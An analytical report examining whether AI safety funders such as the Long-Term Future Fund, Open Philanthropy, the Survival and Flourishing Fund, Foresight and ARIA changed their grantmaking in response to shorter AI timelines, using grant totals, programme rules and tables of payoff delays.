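Another reader asked whether money might become obsolete, which would make it better to spend now. Eth thought it might, but also thought AI could make money more valuable by turning it into useful labour, a possibility MacAskill later used to argue for saving. Eth also believed returns to research spending were roughly logarithmic and thought it prudent to spread spending over the years. None of this would affect the fund much, because it didn't save money for later years, though its donors could still decide when to give.

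### Grants for training and career changes

Timelines should matter most for the Long-Term Future Fund's grants to people changing careers, because these grants take years to produce results. In the 2020 session, Asya Bergal, one of the fund's managers, said that paying a smart person to test their fit for AI safety was a really good use of money. Bergal reasoned that if the person turned out to be good, the fund had in a sense paid for a lifetime of research. In the same period, the fund offered up to $150,000 for a doctorate comparing the development of human intelligence with that of AGI, according to its *November 2020* (2020).

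Gleave saw many of the grants to individuals as a way to support talented people until AI safety organisations had room for them. Those organisations could grow by only 10% to 30% a year while still mentoring new staff properly. Gleave's median guess was that their growth would overtake the supply of new people in three to seven years. To train more researchers, Gleave favoured doctorates on any AI topic with a good supervisor, followed by a job in AI safety, but regretted that the first researchers trained this way would not be ready for three to five years. Someone who expected transformative AI by 2024 could not have recommended this plan, but Gleave didn't say what arrival date it assumed.

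A calculation from the 2023 session can show how much an early arrival would reduce the value of a career. One of the managers estimated that an alignment researcher costs about $100,000 a year. With money growing at 10% a year, paying for one researcher forever costs the same as a single gift of $1 million today, since $100,000 / 0.10 = $1 million. The manager noted that this ignored retirement, and the possibility that AI would force the researcher into retirement or take over. Including a final year is straightforward. If the researcher works for N years, the equivalent gift is:

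$1 million × (1 − 1.1^(−N))

This comes to $978,000 for a 40-year career, $761,000 for 15 years and $379,000 for five. Bringing AI forward by two years reduces the figure by only about 7% if AI is 15 years away, but by a third if it is five years away. Eth's claim that a shift of a few years would rarely change a decision is therefore reasonable for someone whose best guess is 15 years, but much less so for someone whose best guess is five. Retraining makes the difference larger, because a researcher who spends the first two of five years studying has only three left to work.

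The Long-Term Future Fund's managers don't appear to have stopped making career grants as AI advanced. Their call for applications for the first quarter of 2025 still listed people seeking to move into work on existential risk among those the fund frequently supported. The fund also returned to fixed rounds, after more than three years of accepting applications continuously, to reset its funding bar, give donors clearer feedback and tell applicants when to expect an answer. Urgent applications could still be handled faster, but they had to meet a substantially higher bar.

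Its earlier delays also had little to do with beliefs about AI. In 2023, when applications had grown roughly fivefold in a year or two and money was short, applicants waited a median of about one month and an average of two. The managers responded to the shortage by giving nearly all of the money to alignment projects.

### Why the fund closed and where its money went

Caleb Parikh, by then head of the Long-Term Future Fund, announced its closure in 2026. Parikh mentioned that AI progress had been very fast, but did not give shorter timelines as a reason for the closure. Many people were calling for more grantmakers because billions of dollars were on the way from AI company employees. Parikh thought it more important for the field to notice neglected ideas and act on them quickly, which full-time grantmakers find hard because of their past commitments.

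The fund planned to give about $2.8 million, three quarters of the remaining money, to existing applicants and similar projects. Most of it would go through the first round of Lightcone Commons, a platform that Oliver Habryka, another of the fund's managers, had just started. The platform uses the S-process, and the round was expected to distribute between $15 million and $25 million. Tallinn, Moskovitz, the AI Risk Mitigation Fund and several anonymous donors were also taking part.

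When several funders on Lightcone Commons, Habryka's platform, want to support the same project, they split the cost in proportion to how much each is giving away. If one is distributing $8 million and another $2 million, they pay $80,000 and $20,000 of a $100,000 grant. Each funder chooses which evaluators to follow, so a donor who expects AGI within three years could defer to evaluators who agree, while another donor in the same round follows evaluators who expect long timelines. None of the funders has announced choosing evaluators by their timelines.

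Lightcone Commons plans a round about every three months, whereas a Survival and Flourishing Fund round takes six to eight months. Parikh and Habryka were going to help evaluate the first round, so the old fund's donors would still get some of the judgement they had given money for. The platform waived its fees on the fund's money to avoid a conflict of interest. A reader pointed out that the choice of recipients posed a more serious conflict, since in such a small field many of them would be friends or former colleagues of the people choosing them.

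### The Transformative AI Fund's case for spending early

The rest of the money, about $0.9 million, went to the Transformative AI Fund. EA Funds appointed Lowe Lundin, who had led AI grantmaking at the Astralis Foundation, to run it full-time. Most of its grants will be below $150,000, and the fund doesn't expect to make any above about $1 million for the foreseeable future. It wants to give new organisations their first funding, because a $25,000 grant often determines whether someone can try out an idea.

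EA Funds based its case for front-loading on an essay by Nan Ransohoff, *The third wave of American philanthropy*. Ransohoff estimates that wealth from AI could add between $37 billion and $100 billion a year to what donors intend to spend. Much of the early spending would aim to make the transition to advanced AI go well. At that scale, the shortage would shift from money to good places to send it, and Ransohoff argues that the next 12 to 18 months will strongly affect whether enough organisations exist in time.

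EA Funds gave no arrival date for transformative AI. It cited Coefficient Giving's surge in global health spending as a precedent and argued that AI safety needed a similar surge. This argument can't depend on when AI will arrive, because it applies equally well to malaria.

The argument would hold even if the estimate of future donations were far too high. One per cent of Ransohoff's lower figure is $370 million a year, more than ten times what the Long-Term Future Fund gave away in its whole existence. Existing organisations would struggle to use that much. At the growth rates Gleave gave in 2020, they would expand by between 10% and 50% in the 12 to 18 months Ransohoff describes. Those rates are old and were one manager's estimate, but they would have to be far too low for existing organisations to absorb a tenfold increase.

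The argument for starting organisations before the donations come fails if transformative AI arrives too soon. An organisation that receives its first $25,000 at the end of 2026 might be ready for a large grant by the middle of 2028, and would then need time to spend it. If transformative AI arrives in 2028, most of this effort will have been wasted. The argument is about equally strong whether it arrives in 2033 or 2045. A donor confident of very short timelines would do better to support people who can already do useful work.

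Donations and timelines are also connected, because much of the expected money is in shares of AI companies. If AI progress slowed sharply, the new organisations would have more time to grow, but the shares would probably fall and the donors would have less to give. If progress speeds up, there may be a lot of money but very little time to use it. The fund's plan works best if AI companies stay valuable for several years before their systems transform the world.

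The fund's budget is a more immediate problem. Its seed grant would pay for about 40 grants of $25,000 or six of $150,000, and the fund expects most grants to achieve little and a few to succeed spectacularly. If one grant in twenty were a great success, 40 grants would have an 87% chance of including at least one, compared with 26% for six. EA Funds is trying to raise several times more than the seed grant.

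MacAskill's argument for waiting directly challenges this plan, because EA Funds assumes that new organisations will still need human founders and time to develop.

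## Programmes designed around a time horizon

Some funders publish no forecast but set time limits in a programme's rules, such as the length of a grant or the date by which a project must show results. These limits are evidence of a funder's views on timelines only if the funder connects them to the arrival of advanced AI. A doctoral grant may last five years simply because a doctorate takes that long.

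### Programmes that look decades ahead

Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Wendy Schmidt committed $125 million over five years to AI2050, according to the launch announcement from Schmidt Futures, their philanthropic organisation. The programme supports researchers working on hard problems that society must solve to benefit from AI. According to MIT News' *MIT affiliates named Schmidt Sciences AI2050 Fellows*, every fellow's research must address the same question: it is 2050, AI has turned out to be hugely beneficial, so what happened?

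The question sets the year from which fellows look back, but not the year in which any kind of AI arrives, so a researcher who expects AGI in 2028 can answer it as easily as one who expects it in 2048. Schmidt Sciences, which now runs the programme, doesn't appear to have presented 2050 as a forecast. The awards last only two years. In December 2024 it named 25 scholars who would together receive up to $12 million, or at most $480,000 each on average (Schmidt Sciences, 2024). Coefficient Giving's *The Century Fellowship* describes an Open Philanthropy programme named for an even longer horizon. The programme gave two years of support to people early in their careers who wanted to work on challenges the world may face this century, and closed to applications in September 2023.

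Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving, launched the Patient Philanthropy Fund in 2021 with $1 million. Under its rules, the fund invests donations until its management committee finds an exceptional opportunity, which, according to Founders Pledge's *Patient Philanthropy Fund*, "may be years, decades, or even centuries ahead". Until then it gives away less than 1% of its money each year, mainly to maintain its grantmaking skills. It now holds about $3.2 million. Its 2025 grant of $5,393, less than 0.2% of that, went to METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities. Founders Pledge said METR's work would inform decisions about "AI safety timing and preparedness".

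While its committee is waiting, the fund can spend no more than 1% of the original sum a year, so its money would last at least a century even if its investments never grew. That pace suits long AI timelines, but the limit no longer applies once the committee decides to stop waiting. Founders Pledge's *Introducing the Patient Philanthropy Fund* gave the sudden threat of an existential catastrophe as one reason to have a reserve, so the committee could spend everything next year if it thought AI had created such an emergency. The committee includes Philip Trammell, whose research inspired the fund, and Max Daniel, who now works with Coefficient Giving's Short Timelines Special Projects team.

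Founders Pledge doesn't appear to have said what development in AI would justify spending the reserve. It described 2025 as a quiet year for the fund and thought this was appropriate. It intends to make the fund an independent charity when the fund reaches $100 million, or after ten years if it has at least $10 million by then. The fund would have to roughly triple by 2031 to reach $10 million.

### Five-year doctorates

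The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, funds doctoral students through a fellowship named after Vitalik Buterin. According to the institute's *Technical PhD Fellowships*, students receive five years of tuition and fees, $10,000 for research expenses and, in the United States, Britain or Canada, $40,000 a year for living costs. In *Open Phil AI Fellowship*, Bergal (2021) invited applications for up to five years of support from Open Philanthropy, also at $40,000 a year plus tuition, with the possibility of renewal.

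Neither funder based the five years on a forecast of when advanced AI would arrive. Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (2022) said that AI "may eventually" transform civilisation, and that fellows should make its long-term effects a central focus of their research. Future of Life Institute's *Fellowships* argues that AI safety research "may take decades", so it is prudent to start now. Someone who expected AGI in five years could accept this estimate of how long the research takes and conclude that the work won't be finished in time.

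Both funders have cut back.

| Class | Open Philanthropy | Future of Life Institute |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 8 fellows, $2.3 million | no class |
| 2020 | 10 fellows, $2.3 million | no class |
| 2021 | 4 fellows, $1.0 million | no class |
| 2022 | 11 fellows, $1.8 million | 8 fellows |
| 2023 | no class | 3 fellows |
| 2024 | no class | 2 fellows |
| 2025 | no class | 2 fellows |

Five of the 2022 fellows belonged to both schemes, and the two funders split the cost. The schemes together therefore took on 14 new students in 2022, three in 2023 and two in each later year.

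The Future of Life Institute then declined to take applications for any of its fellowships in autumn 2026, including those for postdoctoral researchers and for students of AI governance. It said it was pausing to reassess the programme's direction, and gave no date for reopening. It praised what earlier fellows had achieved and did not mention AI timelines.

As of July 2025, Open Philanthropy's listings for the *Open Phil AI Fellowship* still ended with the 2022 class, and the organisation does not appear to have published a reason. Shorter timelines are one possible explanation. Bergal's call for the 2022 class went out in October 2021, so the next call would have been due around October 2022, two months after Cotra published a revised, earlier median arrival date. But at about the same time, Open Philanthropy's assets fell and it paused new commitments after FTX collapsed, and either of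 these could also have ended the scheme. Open Philanthropy did not turn against doctorates in general, since Berger and Oehlsen still listed support for graduate study among its methods in 2025.

### Results within three years

The Foresight Institute, a research nonprofit, has linked its AI safety grants to short timelines since the programme began in August 2023. It initially planned to give about $1 million a year to projects that could make a significant difference to AI safety "within short timelines". It spent $440,000 on its first ten projects and found twelve more that deserved support but that it couldn't afford. By November 2024 the budget had grown to between $1.5 million and $2 million a year, according to *New funding category open in Foresight's AI Safety Grants*, and the programme had added a fourth funding area, the use of AI to automate research and forecasting.

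In May 2025 the budget rose again, to between $4.5 million and $5.5 million a year. Foresight Institute's *AI Safety Grant Program* (2025) described the focus on risky but potentially valuable projects as a response to "shortening AGI timelines". Assessors were also to consider whether a project could achieve something meaningful before AGI was likely to arrive, and to prioritise projects with concrete milestones in the next one to three years. Foresight did not give a date or a probability for AGI.

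The criterion does not rule out long-term projects, because a project can reach a milestone in three years and still be decades from its goal. Foresight funds work towards whole brain emulation, the attempt to reproduce a brain's workings in software. It reasoned that software based directly on human brains might share human values, and that having such software could reduce the danger from AGI that did not. This would help only if the emulations came in time, so Foresight asked whether researchers could speed the technology up, perhaps with cheaper "lo-fi" methods. One idea was to train a model on video of an animal's whole life, without any data from its brain. A first model of that kind could be a three-year milestone, but a working emulation of a person is much further off.

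Slow capacity building can also fit a three-year horizon. Foresight's past grantees include the training programme MATS. A programme that runs several cohorts a year can easily promise results within that time, even if its graduates do their best work much later.

Foresight's later changes did not consistently move it towards more urgent work. In late 2025, Foresight Institute's *Secure AI Grant* told applicants that the programme was shifting its focus and would fund only a few exceptional projects that round. By mid-2026, Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* gave the annual budget as about $3 million. The programme also covered longevity research and molecular nanotechnology, the building of machines from individual molecules, and projects in those two fields did not have to meet the AI safety criteria. The next call, Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes*,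 closed on 31 October 2026. It kept the criterion about short AGI timelines but included biostasis, the preservation of bodies or brains in the hope of reviving them later.

Foresight has not become quicker to decide either. In 2025 it had four deadlines a year and promised an answer 8 to 12 weeks after each, so an applicant who missed one by a day could wait almost six months, about as long as a round at the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The review for the October 2026 call was expected to take about three months.

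Other funds put speed first without mentioning AGI's arrival. JueYan Zhang runs the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which began in September 2023, according to Schmidt Sciences' *JueYan Zhang*. The fund has raised more than $30 million and committed to more than 150 grants for governance, technical research and testing AI systems. Manifund's *AISTOF, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund* describes it as "structured to be fast" so that it can take opportunities as they emerge. Longview, which advises philanthropists, says the grantmakers behind its Emerging Challenges Fund can act on urgent opportunities "within days". That fund received $1.5 million from 2,171 donors in 2025 and made six grants.

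Neither fund appears to have cited short timelines as its reason for moving quickly, so neither counts as a programme built around an arrival date for AGI. A government may ask for comments on a draft law at short notice even if AGI is thirty years away. One purpose of Longview's 2025 grants was to bring talented people into government, which usually takes far longer than deciding to fund it.

### How ARIA changed course

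Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a government body that funds ambitious research, changed its Safeguarded AI programme because AI was advancing faster than it had expected. ARIA had planned the programme in early 2024, with a budget of £59 million and an end date of 2027. David Dalrymple, the programme's director, wanted to show that powerful AI could do useful work under mathematical guarantees of safety.

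For an electricity grid, for example, engineers would write a mathematical model of the grid and a specification of what must not happen to it. An AI system would propose a way to run the grid, with a proof that the proposal met the specification. A "gatekeeper" would let through only proposals with such a proof. ARIA hoped that successful demonstrations would help build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind such gatekeepers.

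The work had three parts: tools for writing the models and proofs, machine learning to make AI systems good at using those tools, and applications. According to its *Funded projects*, ARIA intended to give a non-profit organisation £18 million for the machine learning. ARIA opened the first phase of the competition in April 2025 (ARIA, 2025).

ARIA cancelled the competition before the end of the year, when applications for the second phase were about to close. Dalrymple explained the decision in ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Every leading model of the previous twelve months had been more capable than Dalrymple expected, and METR's measurements had exceeded expectations too. Many of the abilities that the £18 million was meant to fund now seemed likely to appear soon anyway in AI companies' own models.

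Dalrymple had told two colleagues that ARIA would probably choose no winner. One of them, the chief technology officer, replied, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple had not realised that this was possible, but quickly agreed, and so did the chief executive.

The £18 million, about 30% of the programme's budget, went to the tools instead. In May 2026, Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, gave two reasons for the new plan. In *Safeguarded AI*, she attributes the transfer of the money to the pace of AI progress. The other reason was that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme would concentrate on making society more resilient. That would have been a reason to change the programme's aims even if AI had advanced as planned.

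ARIA also dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems such as energy grids and moved its main effort to cybersecurity. Dalrymple gave "shorter timelines to societal change from AI" as a reason to have an impact sooner, and pointed out that feedback comes much faster in information technology. One early candidate project was a firewall, mathematically proven to work as specified, that could protect the internet connections that electricity and water systems now rely on.

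ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* adds that the agency had thought developers might not make dangerous AI openly available, and that this had proved wrong. ARIA let the existing projects on physical systems finish and did not change the toolmakers' contracts. In its new call, open until 1 July 2026, it asked teams to use existing methods to verify the most ambitious security-critical systems they could.

ARIA responded to shorter timelines by choosing applications that could produce results sooner, but it didn't abandon slow work. Ammann describes the tools as "long-horizon technical bets" and expects their most important uses to come after the programme ends. ARIA dropped the part that AI companies were likely to supply and kept the part that should become more useful as AI improves, since AI agents will be the tools' main users. Another funder with the same timeline might make the opposite choice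 if it doubted that the companies would deliver. ARIA published no arrival date or probability, so outsiders can't tell how much its expectations had to change before it moved the £18 million.

### What a time horizon commits a funder to

| Programme | What the rules or plans fix | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| AI2050 | Two years of support for each fellow | When advanced AI will arrive |
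| Patient Philanthropy Fund | Grants below 1% of the fund in an ordinary year | What counts as an extraordinary opportunity |
| Doctoral fellowships | About five years of support for each student | Whether there will be another class |
| Foresight's grants | Priority for milestones within one to three years | How soon AGI is expected, and when a project's main benefit must come |
| Safeguarded AI | £59 million, with an end in 2027 | Which work the money pays for |

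Foresight and ARIA are the only funders in the table that explained a choice of projects by saying that timelines had become shorter. Foresight gave this reason for a standard it set for new applicants, and ARIA gave it for cancelling a plan it had already announced. The cancellation is stronger evidence that the belief affected decisions, because ARIA had to give up its plan and disappoint applicants who had been preparing for months.

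ARIA could do this fairly easily because it hadn't yet awarded the £18 million. A funder of doctorates has less freedom. The Future of Life Institute can stop admitting students at any time, but under its terms it must support a student who started in 2025 until 2030, even if it comes to expect AGI in 2028. Foresight keeps more control over large multi-year projects by paying in instalments, each of which depends on the previous set of milestones. This makes it easier to act on a new forecast, but researchers have to plan without knowing whether the next payment will come.

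## What the grant records show

If a funder comes to expect transformative AI sooner, its grant records should show a higher spending rate, a larger share of money going to work that produces results quickly, and faster decisions.

A funder could make any of these changes for reasons unrelated to AI's arrival date. A foundation whose shares double in value will probably give more, whatever it believes about timelines. The predictions can also fail for a funder with short timelines. MacAskill, for example, expects AI soon but recommends saving. Grant records are most useful for ruling out simple explanations, such as that a funder panicked after ChatGPT came out.

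### Yearly totals at Open Philanthropy and Coefficient Giving

Published totals for Open Philanthropy's AI grants aren't directly comparable because people have counted different things. *Open Philanthropy's AI grants*, a 2022 analysis of the organisation's grants database, fitted a straight line to the yearly totals. It estimated that giving had risen by $9 million a year and would reach $105 million in 2025 and $170 million in 2030. These figures don't quite agree, since the two predictions imply growth of $13 million a year. The line fitted loosely, with the year accounting for only 40% of the variation in annual giving. The size of a typical grant showed almost no trend.

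The analysis counted only grants that Open Philanthropy had filed under "Potential Risks from Advanced AI", so it left out AI safety grants filed elsewhere. For example, Open Philanthropy gave about $1 million to ARENA, which teaches machine learning engineering to people who want to work on alignment, and filed the grant under capacity building for global catastrophic risks.

A second count, from an analysis on the forum LessWrong that Longterm Wiki quotes, puts Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants from 2017 to 2024 at about $336 million, or 12% of everything it had given. Open Philanthropy has published its own totals for recent years, and *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a 2026 overview of funders on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a separate estimate based on public grant listings.

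| Period | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $80 million | Spending on AI risk, as used in Cook and Corlouer's model |
| 2017–2024 | $336 million in all, or $42 million a year | Grants that the LessWrong analysis classed as AI safety |
| 2024 | $168 million | Commitments to technical AI safety, security and field-building, from Coefficient Giving |
| 2025 | $351 million | The same |
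| 2025 | About $400 million | 226 public grants from two of the organisation's funds, from the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* |
| 2026 | Over $1 billion expected | Commitments, as for 2024 |

The $336 million and $168 million figures can't both be right under the same definition. If Open Philanthropy committed $168 million in 2024, that leaves $168 million of the total for the previous seven years, an average of $24 million a year, yet it spent $80 million in 2021 alone. The LessWrong count is probably much narrower.

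The three figures for 2024 to 2026 come from one organisation using one description, and they show commitments doubling in 2025 and nearly tripling in 2026. In August 2026 alone, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. If the 2021 figure is roughly comparable, growth averaged 28% a year up to 2024 and accelerated sharply after that. The acceleration came around the time Open Philanthropy first wrote, in March 2025, that timelines had seemingly shortened, and more than two years after ChatGPT's release.

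Commitments in 2026 are on course to be about six times those of 2024, but the spending rate has risen only if the money available for AI safety grew by less than that over the same two years. Coefficient Giving doesn't appear to have published how much money was available. Rising share prices and new donors could account for part of a sixfold increase, but it would be surprising if they accounted for all of it.

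The faster spending on global health is a useful comparison. In July 2026 Coefficient Giving raised its support for GiveWell's recommendations that year from $175 million to about $1 billion, according to *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion*. It also lowered its funding threshold from 2,000 times its benchmark to 1,000 times. Global health funding therefore grew about as much, proportionally, as AI safety funding did over two years. Biosecurity funding grew nearly as fast, from $30 million in 2024 to more than $150 million in the first part of 2026, but it is a poorer comparison because AI may make biological attacks easier.

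AI's share of Coefficient Giving's 2026 giving is hard to determine. The Next Web (2026) reported Berger's estimate that the organisation would give away $2 billion that year, about half of it to GiveWell's recommendations. That half, plus over $1 billion for AI and $150 million for biosecurity, exceeds $2 billion without counting farm animals or housing. Presumably some of these figures are for money promised and others for money paid.

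### What Open Philanthropy's money bought

Open Philanthropy's funding appears to have shifted from slow work to quick work. Doctoral fellowships are about the slowest work an AI safety funder can support, and its four classes of fellows between 2019 and 2022 cost $7.4 million in total. In 2025 it expected to spend about $40 million in five months on a single call for technical research. That would be about $8 million a month, roughly double the pace of its technical grants in 2024.

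Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* invited proposals for anything from quick payments for access to AI models, which a researcher could use within weeks, to seed money for new research organisations. It encouraged people who had "barely thought about" the topics to apply, in the hope that they would switch fields. Some of the $40 million was therefore meant to attract newcomers, as the fellowships were.

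The call also gives little information about the rest of the budget. If the $50 million for technical safety research in 2024 and that year's $168 million total are based on the same definition of technical work, 70% of the money went to security and field-building. Field-building includes both career advice that produces results in months and graduate study that takes years.

In 2025 Berger and Oehlsen still included support for academic centres, listing it with think tanks under safeguards. Their essay also described tests for scheming and dangerous capabilities in new models. They gave no amounts for either, so the essay doesn't show whether a funder spending more on model testing would keep the centres' budgets the same or cut them to fund the tests.

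The largest 2026 grants that Coefficient Giving has publicised are for building organisations. The $160 million grant to Resolution is almost as large as the whole AI commitment for 2024. Tsimerman's institute still has to attract mathematicians to the field. A donor who expected transformative AI in 2028 might still make both grants, but they would not be the obvious choices.

Evidence on speed comes mostly from the organisation itself. In its 2025 call, it initially asked for only 300 words and said it aimed to reply within two weeks, though that reply would be an invitation to submit a full proposal, not a grant. By 2026, most grants needed only one approval besides the investigator's. The database can't be used to confirm that decisions became faster because it doesn't include the date each applicant first made contact.

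Grantmakers might also be working faster because they use AI. *How We Use AI to Speed Up Our Work* (Webster, 2026) describes a full-time job at Coefficient Giving, which had not existed a few months earlier, training staff to use AI and building tools for them. The organisation invested in AI once the tools could meaningfully speed up knowledge work. Faster analysis would shorten decision times even at a foundation that expected transformative AI in 2060.

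### The Survival and Flourishing Fund's rounds

The Survival and Flourishing Fund announces an estimate before each round and a total afterwards, so its records are much easier to follow. The table adds up each year's rounds, using the fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* and the later announcements for 2025 and 2026.

| Year | Estimate | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $3.3–4.5 million | $5.4 million |
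| 2021 | $17–22 million | $19.4 million |
| 2022 | $13–18 million | $18.1 million |
| 2023 | $19–31 million | $42.3 million |
| 2024 | $6–19 million | $24.0 million |
| 2025 | $10–20 million | $34.3 million |
| 2026, main round only | $14–28 million | $63.6 million |

The fund usually gives more than it estimates, but the 2026 overshoot was unusually large. The main round that year ended at 2.3 times the top of its estimated range, compared with 1.7 times in 2025 and 1.3 times for the main round of 2024.

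The totals rise sharply in 2023, fall in 2024 and then recover, mostly because of how the fund presents its grants. The total for the second half of 2023 was $21.29 million, but Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) explains that $9.62 million of this came from Lightspeed Grants, a separate programme with its own Recommenders, and that $2.51 million was money paid out earlier in excess of the recommendations. The fund's own S-process recommended $9.16 million in these months after GPT-4 came out, which was near the bottom of its range and less than half of what it had distributed in the first half of the year.

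The drop in 2024 is also smaller than it looks. That year the fund created an Initiative Committee, which makes grants without waiting for applications. The committee's listed grants for 2024 add up to about $16.6 million, including $4 million for safety research at Mila, an AI institute in Montreal. Including these grants brings the 2024 total to $40.6 million, close to the total for 2023.

In 2026, Dustin Moskovitz joined Tallinn as a funder of the main round. The list of grants gives their contributions separately. Moskovitz's add up to about $29 million and Tallinn's to about $34 million, counting the matching pledges as Tallinn's, as the list appears to do. In 2025 Tallinn was the only funder and the total was $34.3 million, so nearly all of the growth in the main round came from Moskovitz.

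Tallinn's giving may still rise in 2026, because he has other commitments. The Survival and Flourishing Fund planned three themed rounds worth $2 million to $4 million each. He is also putting up at least $5 million for a prize, which the fund says is for starting a system in which leading AI companies inspect one another for security risks before they release a model. The size of his fortune isn't public, so neither is the share he gives away.

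### Sorting the largest grants

Nearly every grant in the fund's list has the same stated purpose, "general support", so the only way to sort them by payoff delay is to look at what each organisation mainly does. Here, an organisation has a short delay if its main product can influence AI companies, governments or the public within about two years of payment. Tools already in use, forecasts, tests of AI models, policy advice and campaigns all qualify. An organisation has a long delay if it mainly produces new researchers or basic theory. It goes in the last row if it does both or its main product is unclear.

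The table applies this rule to the ten organisations that received the most money in 2025 and in 2026. It also includes 2021, because two consecutive years can't show much of a trend. Amounts are in millions of dollars and include matching pledges.

| Payoff delay | 2021 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | Centre for Long-Term Resilience 1.9, Centre for the Governance of AI 0.9 | AI Futures Project 2.0, AI Policy Institute 1.6, Machine Intelligence Research Institute 1.6, SecureDNA 1.5, Palisade Research 1.1, RAND 1.0 | METR 2.2, Effective Institutions Project 2.2, Palisade Research 1.8, Oxford China Policy Lab 1.6, PauseAI Global 1.5 |
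| Long | Center on Long-Term Risk 1.2, Center for Applied Rationality 1.2, David Krueger's university group 1.0, Andrew Critch's university research 0.9 | PIBBSS research fellowships 1.0 | None |
| Mixed or unclear | Long-Term Future Fund 2.1, Lightcone and LessWrong 1.9, ALLFED 1.2, EA Infrastructure Fund 0.7 | Lightcone 1.3, FAR AI 0.9, Tarbell Center 0.8 | Lightcone 3.7, Oath Technologies 3.0, Atlas Computing 2.8, AI Alignment Foundation 1.8, Alignment of Complex Systems 1.6 |
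| Share with a short delay | 21% | 69% | 42% |

Between 2021 and 2025, the largest grants shifted substantially towards quick work. Even if everything in the last row for 2021 counted as quick, the 2021 share would be 67%, just under the 2025 figure. But the result depends on a few judgements. For example, SecureDNA screens orders for dangerous DNA, which has little to do with controlling AI. Removing it from the short row lowers the 2025 share to 57%.

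For 2026, the true share could be anywhere from 42% to 100%, because more than half of the money went to organisations in the last row. One of them, Lightcone, which runs the LessWrong forum and a conference venue, received $3.7 million.

The move towards quick work might also have happened without any change in the panel's beliefs about AI, including its timelines, because there was more policy work to fund in 2025 than in 2021. The AI Futures Project, the AI Policy Institute and PauseAI didn't exist in 2021, so that year's panel could not have funded them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute existed but was then known for mathematical research, and has since turned to campaigning against the development of superintelligence.

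The table could also look quite different if the Freedom Track had had other Recommenders. In 2025 its three Recommenders had an estimated budget of $2 million to $4 million but recommended $14 million, almost as much as the six on the main track, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund. They accounted for nearly all the money for both the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's campaign and the PIBBSS fellowships, the one slow grant in that year's top ten.

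Some smaller grants in 2026 fit short timelines poorly. Two organisations that work on extending human life, the Longevity Escape Velocity Foundation and Less Death, received $2.1 million between them, 90% of it from Moskovitz. About $1.7 million went to mathematics with no quick use. The recipients were the Topos Institute, which develops an abstract branch of mathematics called category theory; a category theory conference; and Dovetail, which studies the mathematics of agents. The Earth Species Project, which tries to decode animal communication, received $111,000. Together these grants make up about 6% of the round.

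The fund has made such grants before. It gave $160,000 to the Longevity Research Institute in 2019, and the Topos Institute received about 6% of the fund's money in 2022, compared with 1% in 2026. So neither the longevity grants nor the fall in Topos's share is a sign that the fund has shifted towards or away from long timelines.

The themed rounds are a larger departure. When the Survival and Flourishing Fund announced its plans for 2026, it expected to distribute $20 million to $40 million, with 30% for climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement. For the climate round, it invited work on carbon capture, farming and ecosystems whether or not AI was involved. It called large effects of AI on the environment plausible "over the coming decades". It expected to announce the grants by the end of November 2026. The fund said the themes were meant to reach groups that its earlier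 rounds might have passed over, so the choice reflects a wish for variety. But a fund convinced that only a few years remained would be unlikely to set aside that much for variety.

### Fewer rounds, with a faster side door

The Survival and Flourishing Fund held separate grant rounds for the third and fourth quarters of 2019, then two a year until 2023. Since 2024 it has held one main round a year, so an organisation that misses the deadline may have to wait a year for the next. In 2026, applications closed in April and the fund planned to announce its choices in September.

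Speculation Grants make up for some of this, since the fund pays them throughout the year. By the time it announced its 2025 recommendations, it had paid out about $6.7 million in Speculation Grants, or 19% of the $34.9 million it expected to distribute. Matching pledges made up another $9.7 million, or 28% of the recommended total. Recipients must raise money elsewhere before they can collect these pledges, so a donor who wanted the money spent quickly would have good reason not to require matching.

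### The Long-Term Future Fund

The Long-Term Future Fund has given just under $35 million across more than 820 grants, an average of about $43,000 a grant and just under $4 million a year. It spent $1.4 million in 2020, and the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* gives a best guess of about $3 million a year for its recent giving, so its giving must have peaked in between.

Its spending depended on how much donors gave. Tallinn gave it about $2.1 million through the S-process in 2021, between a quarter and two thirds of what it expected to spend that year, and another $692,000 in the second half of 2023. Its grants could therefore rise simply because a Survival and Flourishing Fund panel had favored its application.

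In 2026, its last year, the fund arranged to give away all its remaining money. The managers' stated reasons for closing it did not include shorter timelines, but a reader with only the accounts might take the high spending rate for a bet that AI was about to arrive.

Sorting the fund's grants by how long they take to produce results would require a description of each one. The fund used to publish these descriptions in payout reports, but the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* notes that it had not posted a report for a long time before it closed. The bulletin describes the fund's grants as mostly between $5,000 and $200,000, for individuals, independent researchers and new projects. The amount of a grant doesn't show how soon results were expected, because the same six months of salary could fund a paper on a current model or the start of a researcher's thirty-year career.

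### What else could produce the same pattern

Several events unrelated to timelines would have produced similar patterns in these records, and some happened at almost the same time as the events that changed people's minds about AI. FTX collapsed in November 2022, the same month OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund's giving more than doubled from 2022 to 2023. Organisations that had been counting on FTX's Future Fund needed money immediately, and the public had just started paying attention to AI. The yearly totals can't separate the effects of these two changes.

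The grants give a little evidence of how funders divide money between short and long timelines. The largest S-process grant of early 2023, $3.2 million, went to the Alignment Research Center team that tests AI models and later became METR. That team's work produces results quickly, but the same round also included $700,000 for a Harvard laboratory studying meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, and $1.2 million for research on feeding people after a global disaster.

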